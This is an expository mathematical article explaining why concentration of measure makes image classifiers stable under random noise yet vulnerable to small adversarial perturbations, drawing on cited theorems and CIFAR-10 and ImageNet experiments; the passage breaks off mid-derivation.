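# Concentration of measure and the robustness of learned features: what holds for most inputs and what fails for the worst ones

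## Concentration, robustness and the difference between most inputs and all inputs

Concentration of measure is a phenomenon in high-dimensional probability and geometry. A smooth function of many independent variables takes almost the same value on almost all of its domain if it does not depend heavily on any one of them. For example, the share of heads in ten thousand fair coin flips is hardly ever far from one half. The theory extends this from averages to a much larger class of functions, most of which have no simple formula.

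A neural network that classifies images is also a function of many variables, since it maps thousands of pixel values to a score for each possible label. Researchers therefore use concentration to argue that random variation in the input changes the network's scores very little, and likewise its features, which are the properties of the input that it represents internally to compute those scores. Yet the same networks make mistakes on images that someone has deliberately altered by amounts too small for a person to notice. Both can be true because a theorem about most inputs allows exceptions, and every input may have an exception very close to it.

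### Lipschitz functions

"Smooth" has an exact meaning here. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if some number $L$ satisfies

$$|f(u)-f(v)| \le L\,\|u-v\|_2 \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, a graduate textbook, lists some standard cases. The linear function $\langle \theta, x\rangle$ has constant $\|\theta\|_2$. Multiplication by a matrix has a constant equal to the matrix's operator norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The length $\|x\|_2$, as a function of $x$, has constant 1. For a differentiable function the constant is at most the length of the steepest gradient.

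When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. A network that alternates matrices with the ReLU operation (which replaces negative numbers with zero and has constant 1) therefore has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of its matrices' operator norms. For ten matrices that each stretch by up to 3, this bound is 59,049. The true constant may be far smaller, but it is still a worst-case quantity, because the function's steepest spot determines it, however flat the function is elsewhere.

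A classifier's label is not a Lipschitz function of the input, because it jumps at the decision boundary. The theorems below apply to the score that determines the label.

### The Gaussian and spherical bounds

Let $X$ be a standard Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions, that is, a list of $d$ independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For every function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

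$$P\big(|f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X)| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2L^2}\right).$$

The dimension $d$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Most of the literature uses this form, but Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024) proved in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* that the inequality holds without the leading factor of 2. They also proved the corresponding result for a point drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in $n > 2$ dimensions, with the bound $\exp(-nt^2/2L^2)$.

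The spherical bound tightens as $n$ grows and the Gaussian bound does not, but only because they are scaled differently. If the sphere has radius $\sqrt{n}$, roughly the length of a typical Gaussian vector, the factor $n$ cancels.

"Nearly constant" is relative to the range the function could have covered. On a sphere of radius 55.4 in 3,072 dimensions, the first coordinate $x_1$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and ranges from −55.4 to 55.4, but it lies between −3 and 3 for about 99.7% of the points.

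The number 3,072 comes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A standard Gaussian vector of that size would look like static, not a photograph. Its squared length is a sum of 3,072 independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 3,072 and standard deviation $\sqrt{6144}\approx 78.4$. Near a length of $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$, a change of 78.4 in the squared length changes the length by about $78.4/(2\times 55.4)\approx 0.71$.

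An exact argument gives the same result. Aubrun and colleagues use the fact that the mean length $\kappa_d$ of a standard Gaussian vector exceeds $\sqrt{d-\tfrac12}$. It is also below $\sqrt{d}$, so for $d=3072$ it lies between 55.421 and 55.426. The variance of the length is $d-\kappa_d^2$, which is less than one half, so the standard deviation is less than 0.71. The length therefore typically varies by less than 1 from draw to draw, although it could take any value from zero upwards. The general bound with $L=1$ gives a probability of at most 7.5 in a million for a deviation of 5 or more. This bound is loose for the length because it has to cover every function with Lipschitz constant 1, including single coordinates, whose standard deviation is 1.

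Gaussian vectors in high dimensions thus lie mostly in a thin shell around a sphere. Yet the Gaussian density is highest at the origin, where the length is 0, which is 55 below its mean. In practice no draw will come near the origin because, as Vershynin explains, there is almost no volume there, but the theorem does not rule that point out.

### The same fact about sets

For a set $A$ and a distance $r$, write $A_r$ for the expansion of $A$, meaning all points within distance $r$ of it. Write $\mu$ for the probability distribution on the space. The concentration function is

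$$\alpha(r)=\sup\{\,1-\mu(A_r) : \mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\,\}.$$

The quantity $\alpha(r)$ is the largest probability that can remain outside a set of probability at least one half after the set is expanded by $r$. The thesis *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* credits the definition to Amir and Milman.

An isoperimetric inequality bounds $\alpha$ by identifying the sets that expand most slowly. These are caps on the sphere and, under the Gaussian distribution, half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Ledoux uses this in *The concentration of measure phenomenon* to show that $\alpha(r)\le e^{-r^2/2}$ in the Gaussian case, whatever the dimension. The exact value is smaller than this bound. A half-space with probability one half, expanded by a distance of 3, contains 99.87% of the probability, and any other set with probability one half expands to contain at least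 as much. In 3,072 dimensions, a distance of 3 is about 5% of the length of a typical vector.

The claim that Lipschitz functions are nearly constant is equivalent to the claim that expansions of large sets fill the space. Aubrun and colleagues give a short argument for this.

Suppose first that expansions fill the space. Let $f$ have Lipschitz constant $L$ and median $M$, and let $A$ be the set where $f\le M$. By the definition of a median, $\mu(A)\ge\tfrac12$. A point within $r$ of $A$ has a value of at most $M+Lr$, so the points where $f$ exceeds $M+Lr$ all lie outside $A_r$, and their probability is at most $\alpha(r)$. The same reasoning applied to $-f$ handles values that are too low. Together,

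$$\mu\big(|f-M|>Lr\big)\le 2\alpha(r).$$

Now suppose that Lipschitz functions are nearly constant, and let $A$ be any set with $\mu(A)\ge\tfrac12$. The distance from $x$ to $A$ has Lipschitz constant 1 as a function of $x$. It is never negative and is zero on at least half the space, so its median is 0. Because the distance is nearly constant, it rarely exceeds $r$, and the points where it does are exactly those outside $A_r$.

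The proof uses nothing special about spheres or Gaussians, so with small changes it works for any probability distribution on a space with a distance. The mean can replace the median, with slightly different constants. Talagrand stated all the theorems in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* for sets, though he granted that functions are potentially the more important case.

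Ledoux traces the idea to Émile Borel and Paul Lévy. In 1914 Borel gave the law of large numbers a geometric form by showing that most of a high-dimensional cube lies near the plane through its centre perpendicular to its long diagonal. In 1919 Lévy found that functions with small oscillations on a high-dimensional sphere are almost constant. These results had little influence for the next half century. In 1970 Vitali Milman used Lévy's inequality for a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem, which says that every high-dimensional convex body has a nearly ellipsoidal slice whose dimension grows with the logarithm of the body's dimension. He picked the slice at random and used concentration to show that most slices would work. Michel Talagrand extended the theory to functions of many independent variables of almost any kind, in a series of papers that began in 1988 according to *Maximal Inequalities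 and Some Applications* (2022). That work was among the reasons for his 2024 Abel Prize, and *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (Guédon and Prochno, 2024) traces its uses from random graphs to machine learning. Mikhail Gromov reformulated concentration in terms of the "observable diameter" of a space, the width of the interval into which nearly all values of any function with Lipschitz constant 1 must fall. For the unit sphere, the observable diameter shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dimension $n$ grows, although the sphere itself stays the same size.

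### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, chosen to make the model's output wrong at $x'=x+\delta$. Two measures of its size are common. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.03, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the perturbation has $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.03 and $\ell_2$ norm $0.03\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.7$. A perturbation with the same $\ell_2$ norm could be plainly visible if it were confined to a few pixels. The Gaussian and spherical bounds above use $\ell_2$, and converting a result from one norm to the other can introduce a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$.

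Adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input has a harmful perturbation within a given distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{Risk}_\varepsilon = P_x\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \text{ is adversarial}\big).$$

The definition averages over $x$, but for each $x$ it uses the worst nearby point $x'$. It requires only that a bad $x'$ exists, and finding it may take more computation than any attacker has.

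It also does not specify what makes $x'$ bad. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different criteria in the literature. Here $h(x)$ is the classifier's label and $c(x)$ is the true label.

| Definition | $x'$ is adversarial when | Risk of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prediction | $h(x')\ne h(x)$ | can be high |
| Error region | $h(x')\ne c(x')$ | always zero |
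| Original label ("corrupted instance") | $h(x')\ne c(x)$ | can be high |

The definitions differ most in the last column. Suppose that the true label depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive, and that the classifier applies exactly this rule. An input with $x_1=0.01$ has neighbours on the other side of zero, where the prediction changes, as it should, because the true label changes too. The input is vulnerable under the first and third definitions but not under the second.

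The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Diochnos and colleagues showed this with a small learning problem in which the inputs are random strings of bits. The true rule and the learned rule are both conjunctions: each outputs 1 only if every bit on its own list is 1. Suppose the learned rule lists 100 bits and the true rule lists 5. The learned rule almost always outputs 0 on a random string, and changing that output takes about 50 flips on average, so the rule looks very robust by the first definition. But at most 5 flips are enough to make the true label 1, and the learned rule will nearly always still output 0, which is now an error. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average distance to an error is at most 6 flips.

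They recommend the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one that guarantees $x'$ is misclassified. The choice usually matters less for image classifiers. If the classifier is right about $x$ and a small change never alters the true label, all three definitions pick out the same points. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, judge that accurate classifiers come close to this in practice. The choice matters a good deal for theorems, because a proof about the error region doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and a proof about changed predictions may include changes that are correct.

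### The order of the quantifiers

Compare two statements about a function $f$:

1. For most $x$, $f(x)$ is near its mean.
2. For most $x$, every $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ has $f(x')$ near $f(x)$.

Concentration delivers the first. Robustness to an adversary is the second, and it does not follow.

A function of a single coordinate can serve as a counterexample. Let $f(x)=1$ when $x_1$ lies within half a millionth of a whole number, and $f(x)=0$ otherwise. Then $f$ is 1 on a stack of very thin parallel sheets, one unit apart. A Gaussian $x$ lands in a sheet with probability about one in a million, so $f$ is highly concentrated. Yet every point is within distance one half of a sheet, which is less than 1% of the length of a typical vector in 3,072 dimensions. Statement 1 therefore holds with probability 0.999999, while statement 2 fails for every $x$ once $\varepsilon$ reaches one half.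 Sloping the edges of the sheets to make $f$ continuous changes little. The function then has a Lipschitz constant of at least two million, which tests on random inputs are unlikely to reveal.

A small Lipschitz constant would rule this example out. If $f$ has constant $L$, then $f(x')$ differs from $f(x)$ by at most $L\varepsilon$ for every pair of points at distance $\varepsilon$. So the Lipschitz condition that the concentration theorem assumes is already a guarantee against an adversary, and a stronger one than statement 2. The guarantee is useful only if $L\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance between the score and the threshold at which the label changes.

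Suppose a classifier has the score $f(x)=x_1$, so $L=1$, and raises an alarm when $x_1>3$. It raises no alarm on 99.87% of Gaussian inputs. Adding 6 to $x_1$ triggers the alarm for every input with $x_1>-3$, which is also 99.87% of inputs. This change is about 11% of a typical input's length. Every theorem so far holds here, since the score is smooth and concentrated, and the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label. But its adversarial risk at distance 6, under the changed-prediction definition, is almost 1.

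Let $E$ be the set of bad inputs. Statement 1 bounds its probability, $\mu(E)$. An adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ succeeds from any point within $\varepsilon$ of $E$, so the adversarial risk is $\mu(E_\varepsilon)$, where the expansion $E_\varepsilon$ is the set of all such points. Concentration of measure is the theorem that expansions have large probability. Vershynin notes that the starting set need not hold half the probability and may even be exponentially small. Proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable start from this fact.

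The same gap opens when the randomness sits in the model instead of the input. A per-input guarantee holds with high probability for any one $x$ fixed before the random draw. A uniform guarantee holds with high probability for all $x$ in some set at once, and so also for an $x$ that an adversary picks after seeing the draw:

$$\text{for every } x,\; P(\text{failure at } x)\le p \qquad\text{against}\qquad P(\text{failure at some } x)\le p.$$

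A random projection can nearly preserve the lengths of most vectors while sending others to zero. Suppose we project vectors from 3,072 dimensions onto a random 300-dimensional subspace and rescale them to make up for the lost length. Vershynin proves from concentration on the sphere that any one vector fixed in advance very probably keeps its length, up to a small relative error. But every such projection sends a 2,772-dimensional space of vectors to zero, so it fails at some $x$ with probability 1, even though the probability of failure at any given $x$ is small. Someone who knows the projection can compute a failing vector with a few lines of linear algebra.

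The guarantee can still hold for all the vectors in a finite list at once. Vershynin adds up the failure probabilities over all the differences between $N$ points, and the total stays small if the dimension of the subspace is at least a constant times $\log N$, where the constant depends on the error allowed. For a continuous set of inputs, $N$ is replaced by a covering number, the number of small balls needed to cover the set.

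## Why random noise rarely changes a network's output

Camera sensor noise does not depend on the network that later classifies the photograph, so a per-input guarantee is enough, and concentration provides one. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image $x_0$, a score $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ becomes $f(x_0+\sigma Z)$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian vector. This noisy score has Lipschitz constant at most $\sigma L$ as a function of $Z$, so the Gaussian bound applies with $\sigma L$ in place of $L$.

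The noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, and a worst-case perturbation of that length could move the score by up to $L\sigma\sqrt d$. Random noise moves the score more than $4\sigma L$ from its average in fewer than one in a thousand draws.

The argument assumes that the noise spreads its randomness over many directions and is drawn independently of the function. It also assumes that the score is smooth at the scale of the noise, so that $\sigma L$ is small compared with the distance from the score to the threshold where the label changes.

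### The gap for a linear score

For the score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a vector of weights, a few lines of algebra give the size of the gap. Let the noise be $ru$, with length $r$ and a direction $u$ drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. Turn the axes so that $w$ lies along the first one. The score then changes by $r\|w\|u_1$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1 and by symmetry all have the same average, so $u_1^2$ averages $1/d$, and the typical change is

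$$\frac{r\|w\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

An attacker who knows $w$ can instead add $rw/\|w\|$, which changes the score by $r\|w\|$. No perturbation of length $r$ can change it more. This change is $\sqrt d$ times the typical effect of random noise of the same length, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In 3,072 dimensions, noise achieves a tenth of the attacker's effect only about once in 70 million draws.

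Suppose that $x_0$ lies at distance $\varepsilon$ from the boundary where the label changes. An attack can succeed with a perturbation of length just over $\varepsilon$, while random noise doesn't cross the boundary often until its length is around $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. At a third of that length, noise crosses about once in 700 draws. Tests with random noise can therefore make the classifier look stable at lengths between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where attacks succeed.

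*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyzes perturbations between pure noise and a full attack. In its "semi-random" regime, the attacker picks the best perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. Projecting $w$ onto such a subspace shrinks its length by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, for the same reason that random projections nearly preserve lengths after rescaling. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one that would work without this restriction. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times the minimum length, which may still be too small to see.

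They extended the law to curved boundaries, provided the boundary bends very little. They measured bending by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point while staying on one side of it. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the proof requires every such radius to be more than 15,000 times the length of the shortest attack. They had no way to check this for a real network, so they looked at two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which were nearly straight except where three classes met. The law was still accurate on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset, where attacks within a random 1% of the dimensions averaged 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted length.

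### When a premise fails

Suppose the "noise" makes the whole image brighter or darker by a random amount. It changes all 3,072 values, but they all move together, so the randomness has one dimension. If $w$ points roughly in that direction, the score changes about as much as under an attack. Loss of contrast is similar, since it moves an image along a single line towards uniform grey. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. This network was more accurate than an ordinary one under pixel noise, but under the most severe contrast change it got 55% of images right, against 85% for the ordinary network.

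The smoothness premise is the hardest to establish. Multiplying ten operator norms of 3 gave a Lipschitz bound of 59,049. With that value of $L$ and a threshold one unit away, the Gaussian bound is useful only if $\sigma$ is below about four millionths of the range from black to white. Real networks tolerate far more noise than that, so they must be much less steep in most places than the worst-case bound allows. Researchers have to measure how steep a trained network is, although theory can supply typical slopes for networks with random weights.

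An attack violates the third premise because the attacker computes the vector $rw/\|w\|$ from $w$. Random noise is as likely to land near that vector as near any other point on the sphere. Keeping the most damaging of many random directions also violates the premise, but much more weakly. With 2,000 directions in 3,072 dimensions, the one kept typically achieves about 6% of the attacker's effect on a linear score.

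Concentration keeps the noisy score near its average under noise, but the argument's premises don't guarantee that this average is near the clean image's score. For example, $f(x)=\|x-x_0\|$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and is 0 at the clean image $x_0$, but with $\sigma=0.1$ in 3,072 dimensions it is almost always close to 5.5. The average and the clean score are equal when the score is linear, because the noise averages to zero, but they can differ for a network, and heavy noise does change labels.

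### Noise near a flat boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call the combination of noise tolerance and vulnerability "the paradox of apparent stability". Their first theorem concerns one image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ from a flat boundary in $n$ dimensions. If $z$ is uniform on the ball of radius $\delta\ge\varepsilon$ around $x$, then

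$$P(z \text{ is on the other side})\le \frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

The bound follows from comparing volumes. The boundary cuts a cap off the ball. Every point of the cap lies within $\sqrt{\delta^2-\varepsilon^2}$ of the centre of the cap's flat face, so the cap fits inside half a ball of that radius. The volume of a ball is proportional to the $n$th power of its radius, so dividing the half-ball's volume by the original ball's volume gives the bound.

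The theorem makes no assumption about where $x$ came from. It implies that a search for attacks by random sampling would need a number of draws that grows exponentially with the dimension. (Certificates built from noise are a separate matter, because they use the draws to estimate an average.)

Next they put a data distribution into the model. Two classes occupy balls of radius 1, with centres at $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ on the first axis, and the classifier checks the sign of $x_1$. The data need not be uniform within each ball, but the density can be at most $A$ times the uniform density. Four bounds follow:

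- The classifier is right with probability at least $1-\frac12A(1-\varepsilon^2)^{n/2}$.
- A random data point has a successful attack of length at most $\delta$ with probability at least $1-\frac12A(1-(\delta-\varepsilon)^2)^{n/2}$.
- Random noise from a ball of radius $\delta$ produces an error with probability at most $A\big(1-(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1+\delta})^2\big)^{n/2}$.
- Take two points of the same class. With probability at least $\big(1-A(1-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{4})^{n/2}\big)^2$, every perturbation that pushes one of them more than $\gamma$ past the boundary also changes the label of the other.

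The last bound concerns "universal" attacks, which are single perturbations that work on most images of a class. Sutton and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the loss points exactly along the best attack direction, so the attacker doesn't need to search for it.

When $\varepsilon=0.1$, $n=3{,}072$ and the data are uniform (so $A=1$), the classifier errs on at most one in ten million points, even though the balls would overlap almost completely in a drawing. All but one in ten million points have a successful attack of length 0.2, while random noise from a ball of radius 0.2 causes an error at most about twice in 100,000 draws. Concentration inside each ball explains this. The first coordinate of a uniform point has a standard deviation of only 0.018 around the centre, so nearly all points of a class lie about 0.1 from the boundary.

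The model explains why noise misses a nearby boundary, but not why a network's boundary is so close to photographs. In the model, an attack succeeds if the output differs from the original label. But a push of 0.2 along the first axis turns a uniform draw from one ball into a uniform draw from the other, so the pushed point is indistinguishable from a genuine member of the other class, whereas an attacked photograph of a cat still looks like a cat.

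A more general version of the theorem allows any data distribution and a boundary whose height above a plane varies. The exponential bound on random errors then holds only if the boundary's slope stays below 1 (45 degrees). For steeper boundaries, the theorem covers only points so far away that no perturbation of the given length could reach the boundary.

### A case in which the gap disappears

The gap also depends on a margin between the data and the boundary. In a second model, Sutton and colleagues cut one ball in half, assign each half to a different class, and separate the flat faces by $2\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that noise of a fixed length changes the label shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, but when $\varepsilon=0$, they prove that it stays above a positive constant in every dimension.

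In the second case a typical point lies about $1/\sqrt n$ from the boundary, and noise from a ball of radius $\delta$ moves it about $\delta/\sqrt n$ toward or away from the boundary. Both distances shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows. Treating them as independent normal variables gives a limiting error rate of $\arctan(\delta)/\pi$. At $\delta=1$ this is one quarter, high enough that testing a handful of noisy copies would quickly reveal the problem.

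A margin of $\varepsilon$ protects against random noise of length $r$ when $\varepsilon$ is several times $r/\sqrt d$, but it protects against an attacker who can move the input by $r$ only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $r$. The margin that makes a classifier accurate and tolerant of noise also makes its vulnerability to attack hard to detect by sampling.

### Experiments on image classifiers

To test this on real networks, Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 45 problems, one for each pair of classes, and trained a small convolutional network on each. To attack each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once, tried 256 step lengths between 0 and 5 in that direction, and recorded the shortest one that changed the label. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length, and counted the image as flipped if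 any of them changed the label.

They did the same for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and for German traffic signs. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used two networks that others had trained and 20,480 validation images. The table gives results on test or validation images. For the first three datasets, each figure is a median over neighbouring class pairs (nine pairs for CIFAR-10).

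| Dataset | Attackable images | Flipped by noise 2× as long | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The noise columns give the share of attackable images whose label changed in at least one of 2,000 random draws, so they make noise look more dangerous than it is. For one CIFAR-10 image of a cat, the attack had length 1.94. Noise ten times as long, which would hide the picture under static, changed the label in 83 of 2,000 draws. For an image of an aeroplane with an attack of length 0.39, noise ten times as long as the attack changed the label in 4 of 2,000 draws.

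### Why the flat boundary predicts too few errors

These results agree with the theory in direction but not in size. The comparison below, which Sutton and colleagues do not make, puts their CIFAR-10 figures next to what their first theorem allows in 3,072 dimensions if the attack they found is the shortest one.

| Noise length relative to attack | Flat-boundary bound, per draw | Bound for 2,000 draws | Images flipped |
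|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $6\times10^{-193}$ | $10^{-189}$ | 0.17% |
| 5× | $3\times10^{-28}$ | $6\times10^{-25}$ | 2.57% |
| 10× | $10^{-7}$ | 0.02% | 40.57% |

For ImageNet, with 150,528 dimensions, noise ten times as long as the attack should change the output with a probability of at most about $10^{-329}$ per draw under the bound. But it flipped 1.4% and 2.5% of the attackable images. Sampling error cannot explain this, so the boundary is not flat or the attacks were not the shortest possible.

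Some of the attacks were certainly longer than the distance to the boundary. No perturbation shorter than that distance can change a label, whatever the boundary's shape, yet on some class pairs, noise no longer than the attack changed the labels of a few images, up to 0.26% of the attackable test images. This is unsurprising because the method follows one gradient and tries step lengths about 0.02 apart, so for an image 0.002 from the boundary it records an attack ten times too long.

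Overshooting might explain the CIFAR-10 results on its own. If the boundary is flat and the recorded attack is $s$ times as long as the shortest, at least one of 2,000 draws has a 50% chance of succeeding when $s$ is 8.2 for the 2× noise, 3.3 for the 5× noise and 1.6 for the 10× noise. This would roughly produce the observed rates if two fifths of the attacks were at least 1.6 times the shortest length, one in forty at least 3.3 times, and one in six hundred at least 8.2 times. For ImageNet, around one image in fifty would need an attack at least about 11 times the shortest length, which is harder to believe.

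Better attacks bring the measurements closer to the theory. Ford and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit. For each image, they also found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, it would lie $2.33\sigma$ from the image. With $\sigma=0.1$, that puts an error at distance 0.23 from a CIFAR-10 image, while the noise has length 5.54. Most images in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests lay close to this prediction, and an adversarially trained network departed from it the most. But their test is less demanding than that of Sutton and colleagues, whose 5× noise would have to reach 11 standard deviations to cross a flat boundary, because a 1% error rate corresponds to only 2.3. A boundary that looks flat at 2.3 standard deviations can still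 produce far more errors at 11 than a flat one would.

A small amount of bending is enough to do that. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius $R$ and the image is just inside it, at a distance $\varepsilon$ from the surface equal to the length of the attack. Noise of length $r$ is almost exactly perpendicular to the line from the centre to the image, so by Pythagoras it carries the image outside once $r^2$ exceeds about $2R\varepsilon$. If the noise is five times as long as the attack, most draws cross the boundary when its radius is 12 attack lengths. If the noise is ten times as long, most draws cross at a radius of 50 attack lengths. If the boundary curves away from the image instead, errors are even rarer than with a flat boundary.

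In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured such bending in CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they searched for the shortest attack, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The boundary was only a little farther away in each new direction, and it stayed close in random mixtures of those directions too. Flat boundaries could not produce this result, because a linear classifier with ten labels has at most nine boundaries around an image, so the search would find none to cross from the tenth direction on.

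Random noise can remain very unlikely to cause an error even when the boundary is nearby in many directions. Fifty flat pieces, all at the attack's distance, would raise the chance of an error at most fifty-fold, from $10^{-28}$ to about $10^{-26}$. How the boundary curves between these pieces matters more, but the measurements are mixed. Paiton and colleagues found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined. It was much stronger within the subspaces spanned by attacks than within random subspaces, which are more relevant to noise because its direction is random.

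A third possible explanation, that images have fewer effective dimensions than pixels, fails for a flat boundary, because the calculation assumes only that the noise is spread evenly over all the pixel values, as it was in the experiment. It also doesn't fit the observed rates, which would require about 80 dimensions for the 2× noise, 430 for the 5× noise and 1,200 for the 10× noise if every image were alike. Variation in attack quality from image to image explains that pattern much more naturally. Overshooting attacks therefore look like the main cause on CIFAR-10, with curvature probably contributing, and more so on ImageNet.

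### Training on noisy images

Training on noisy images did not make networks harder to attack when Sutton and colleagues tried it on nine CIFAR-10 class pairs, with fresh noise each time the network processed an image. It might have helped by pushing the boundary away from the images, if noise and attacks both cause errors by crossing the same boundary. Noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel value lowered the median test accuracy from 95.80% to 94.75% and raised the median share of attackable images from 89.96% to 95.30%. With noise of up to 1, the whole range from black to white, accuracy fell to 84.00% and 97.13% of the correctly classified images were attackable. The lighter noise also shortened the average successful attack on all nine pairs. That may only mean that the gradient pointed more directly towards the nearest boundary, since the attack relies on a single gradient.

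*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, used stronger attacks. These are its results for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard battery of attacks, and the noise added to each pixel value is drawn uniformly from the stated range.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Correct under noise of ±0.03 | Under noise of ±0.12 | Under AutoAttack |
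|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The two noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Noise training helped against noise but had no measurable effect against AutoAttack. Adversarial training helped against both but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points. A variant of noise training that concentrates on the most damaging random draws got 33% of images correct under a 20-step PGD attack but, like standard noise training, 0% under AutoAttack.

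Part of the reason is that training uses few noise samples per image. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200 passes through the data, so each image appeared with 200 samples of noise. An error that noise triggers once in ten million draws will almost never appear in the 200 samples around a given image, so training is unlikely to correct it.

In other experiments, training with Gaussian noise made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement against small attacks, though less than adversarial training gave. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with nearly unlimited training data. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could produce removed 90% of adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect when the attacker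 was unrestricted.

The flat-boundary formula shows how a network trained on noise can improve and still score zero on a benchmark. If training doubles the noise level at which the network has a 1% error rate, it also doubles the distance to the boundary, for example from 0.23 to 0.46. But a change of 0.03 in every pixel value has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.7. For a flat boundary to lie that far away, the network would have to be 99% accurate under noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 in each pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. When Ford and colleagues trained with a standard deviation of 0.15, their network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The unlimited data in Kindermans and Staats's task may have removed this gap between training and test accuracy.

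## From one input to every input: union bounds and adaptively chosen inputs

When a function is random, such as a random projection or a network with random weights, a guarantee for each single input can sometimes be extended to all inputs at once. The main tool is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities for individual inputs, as it did when extending the random projection's guarantee to a finite list of vectors. For a continuous set of inputs, the argument begins by choosing finitely many representatives.

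### Covering the inputs with small balls

Let $A$ be a random matrix that maps $n$ dimensions to $k$. The aim is to bound its operator norm $\|A\|$.

The first step is to cover the unit sphere with balls of radius $\rho$ centred on the sphere. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010) shows that $(1+2/\rho)^n$ balls are enough. We pick points on the sphere one at a time, each more than $\rho$ away from all earlier picks, until no such point remains. Every point of the sphere is then within $\rho$ of a pick. Balls of radius $\rho/2$ around the picks do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\rho/2$, so comparing volumes shows that there are at most $(1+2/\rho)^n$ picks.

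Next, we apply the tail bound at each centre and add up the failure probabilities. If $A$ stretches each fixed vector by more than $s$ with probability at most $p$, then it stretches at least one centre by more than $s$ with probability at most $(1+2/\rho)^n\,p$.

The points between the centres remain. Let $x$ be the unit vector that $A$ stretches most, and let $y$ be a centre within $\rho$ of it. The images $Ax$ and $Ay$ are at most $\rho\|A\|$ apart, so $\|Ay\|\ge(1-\rho)\|A\|$. If no centre stretches by more than $s$, then $\|A\|$ is at most $s/(1-\rho)$. *Finite-time Identification of Stable Linear Systems* puts the whole argument into one inequality, which in the present notation is

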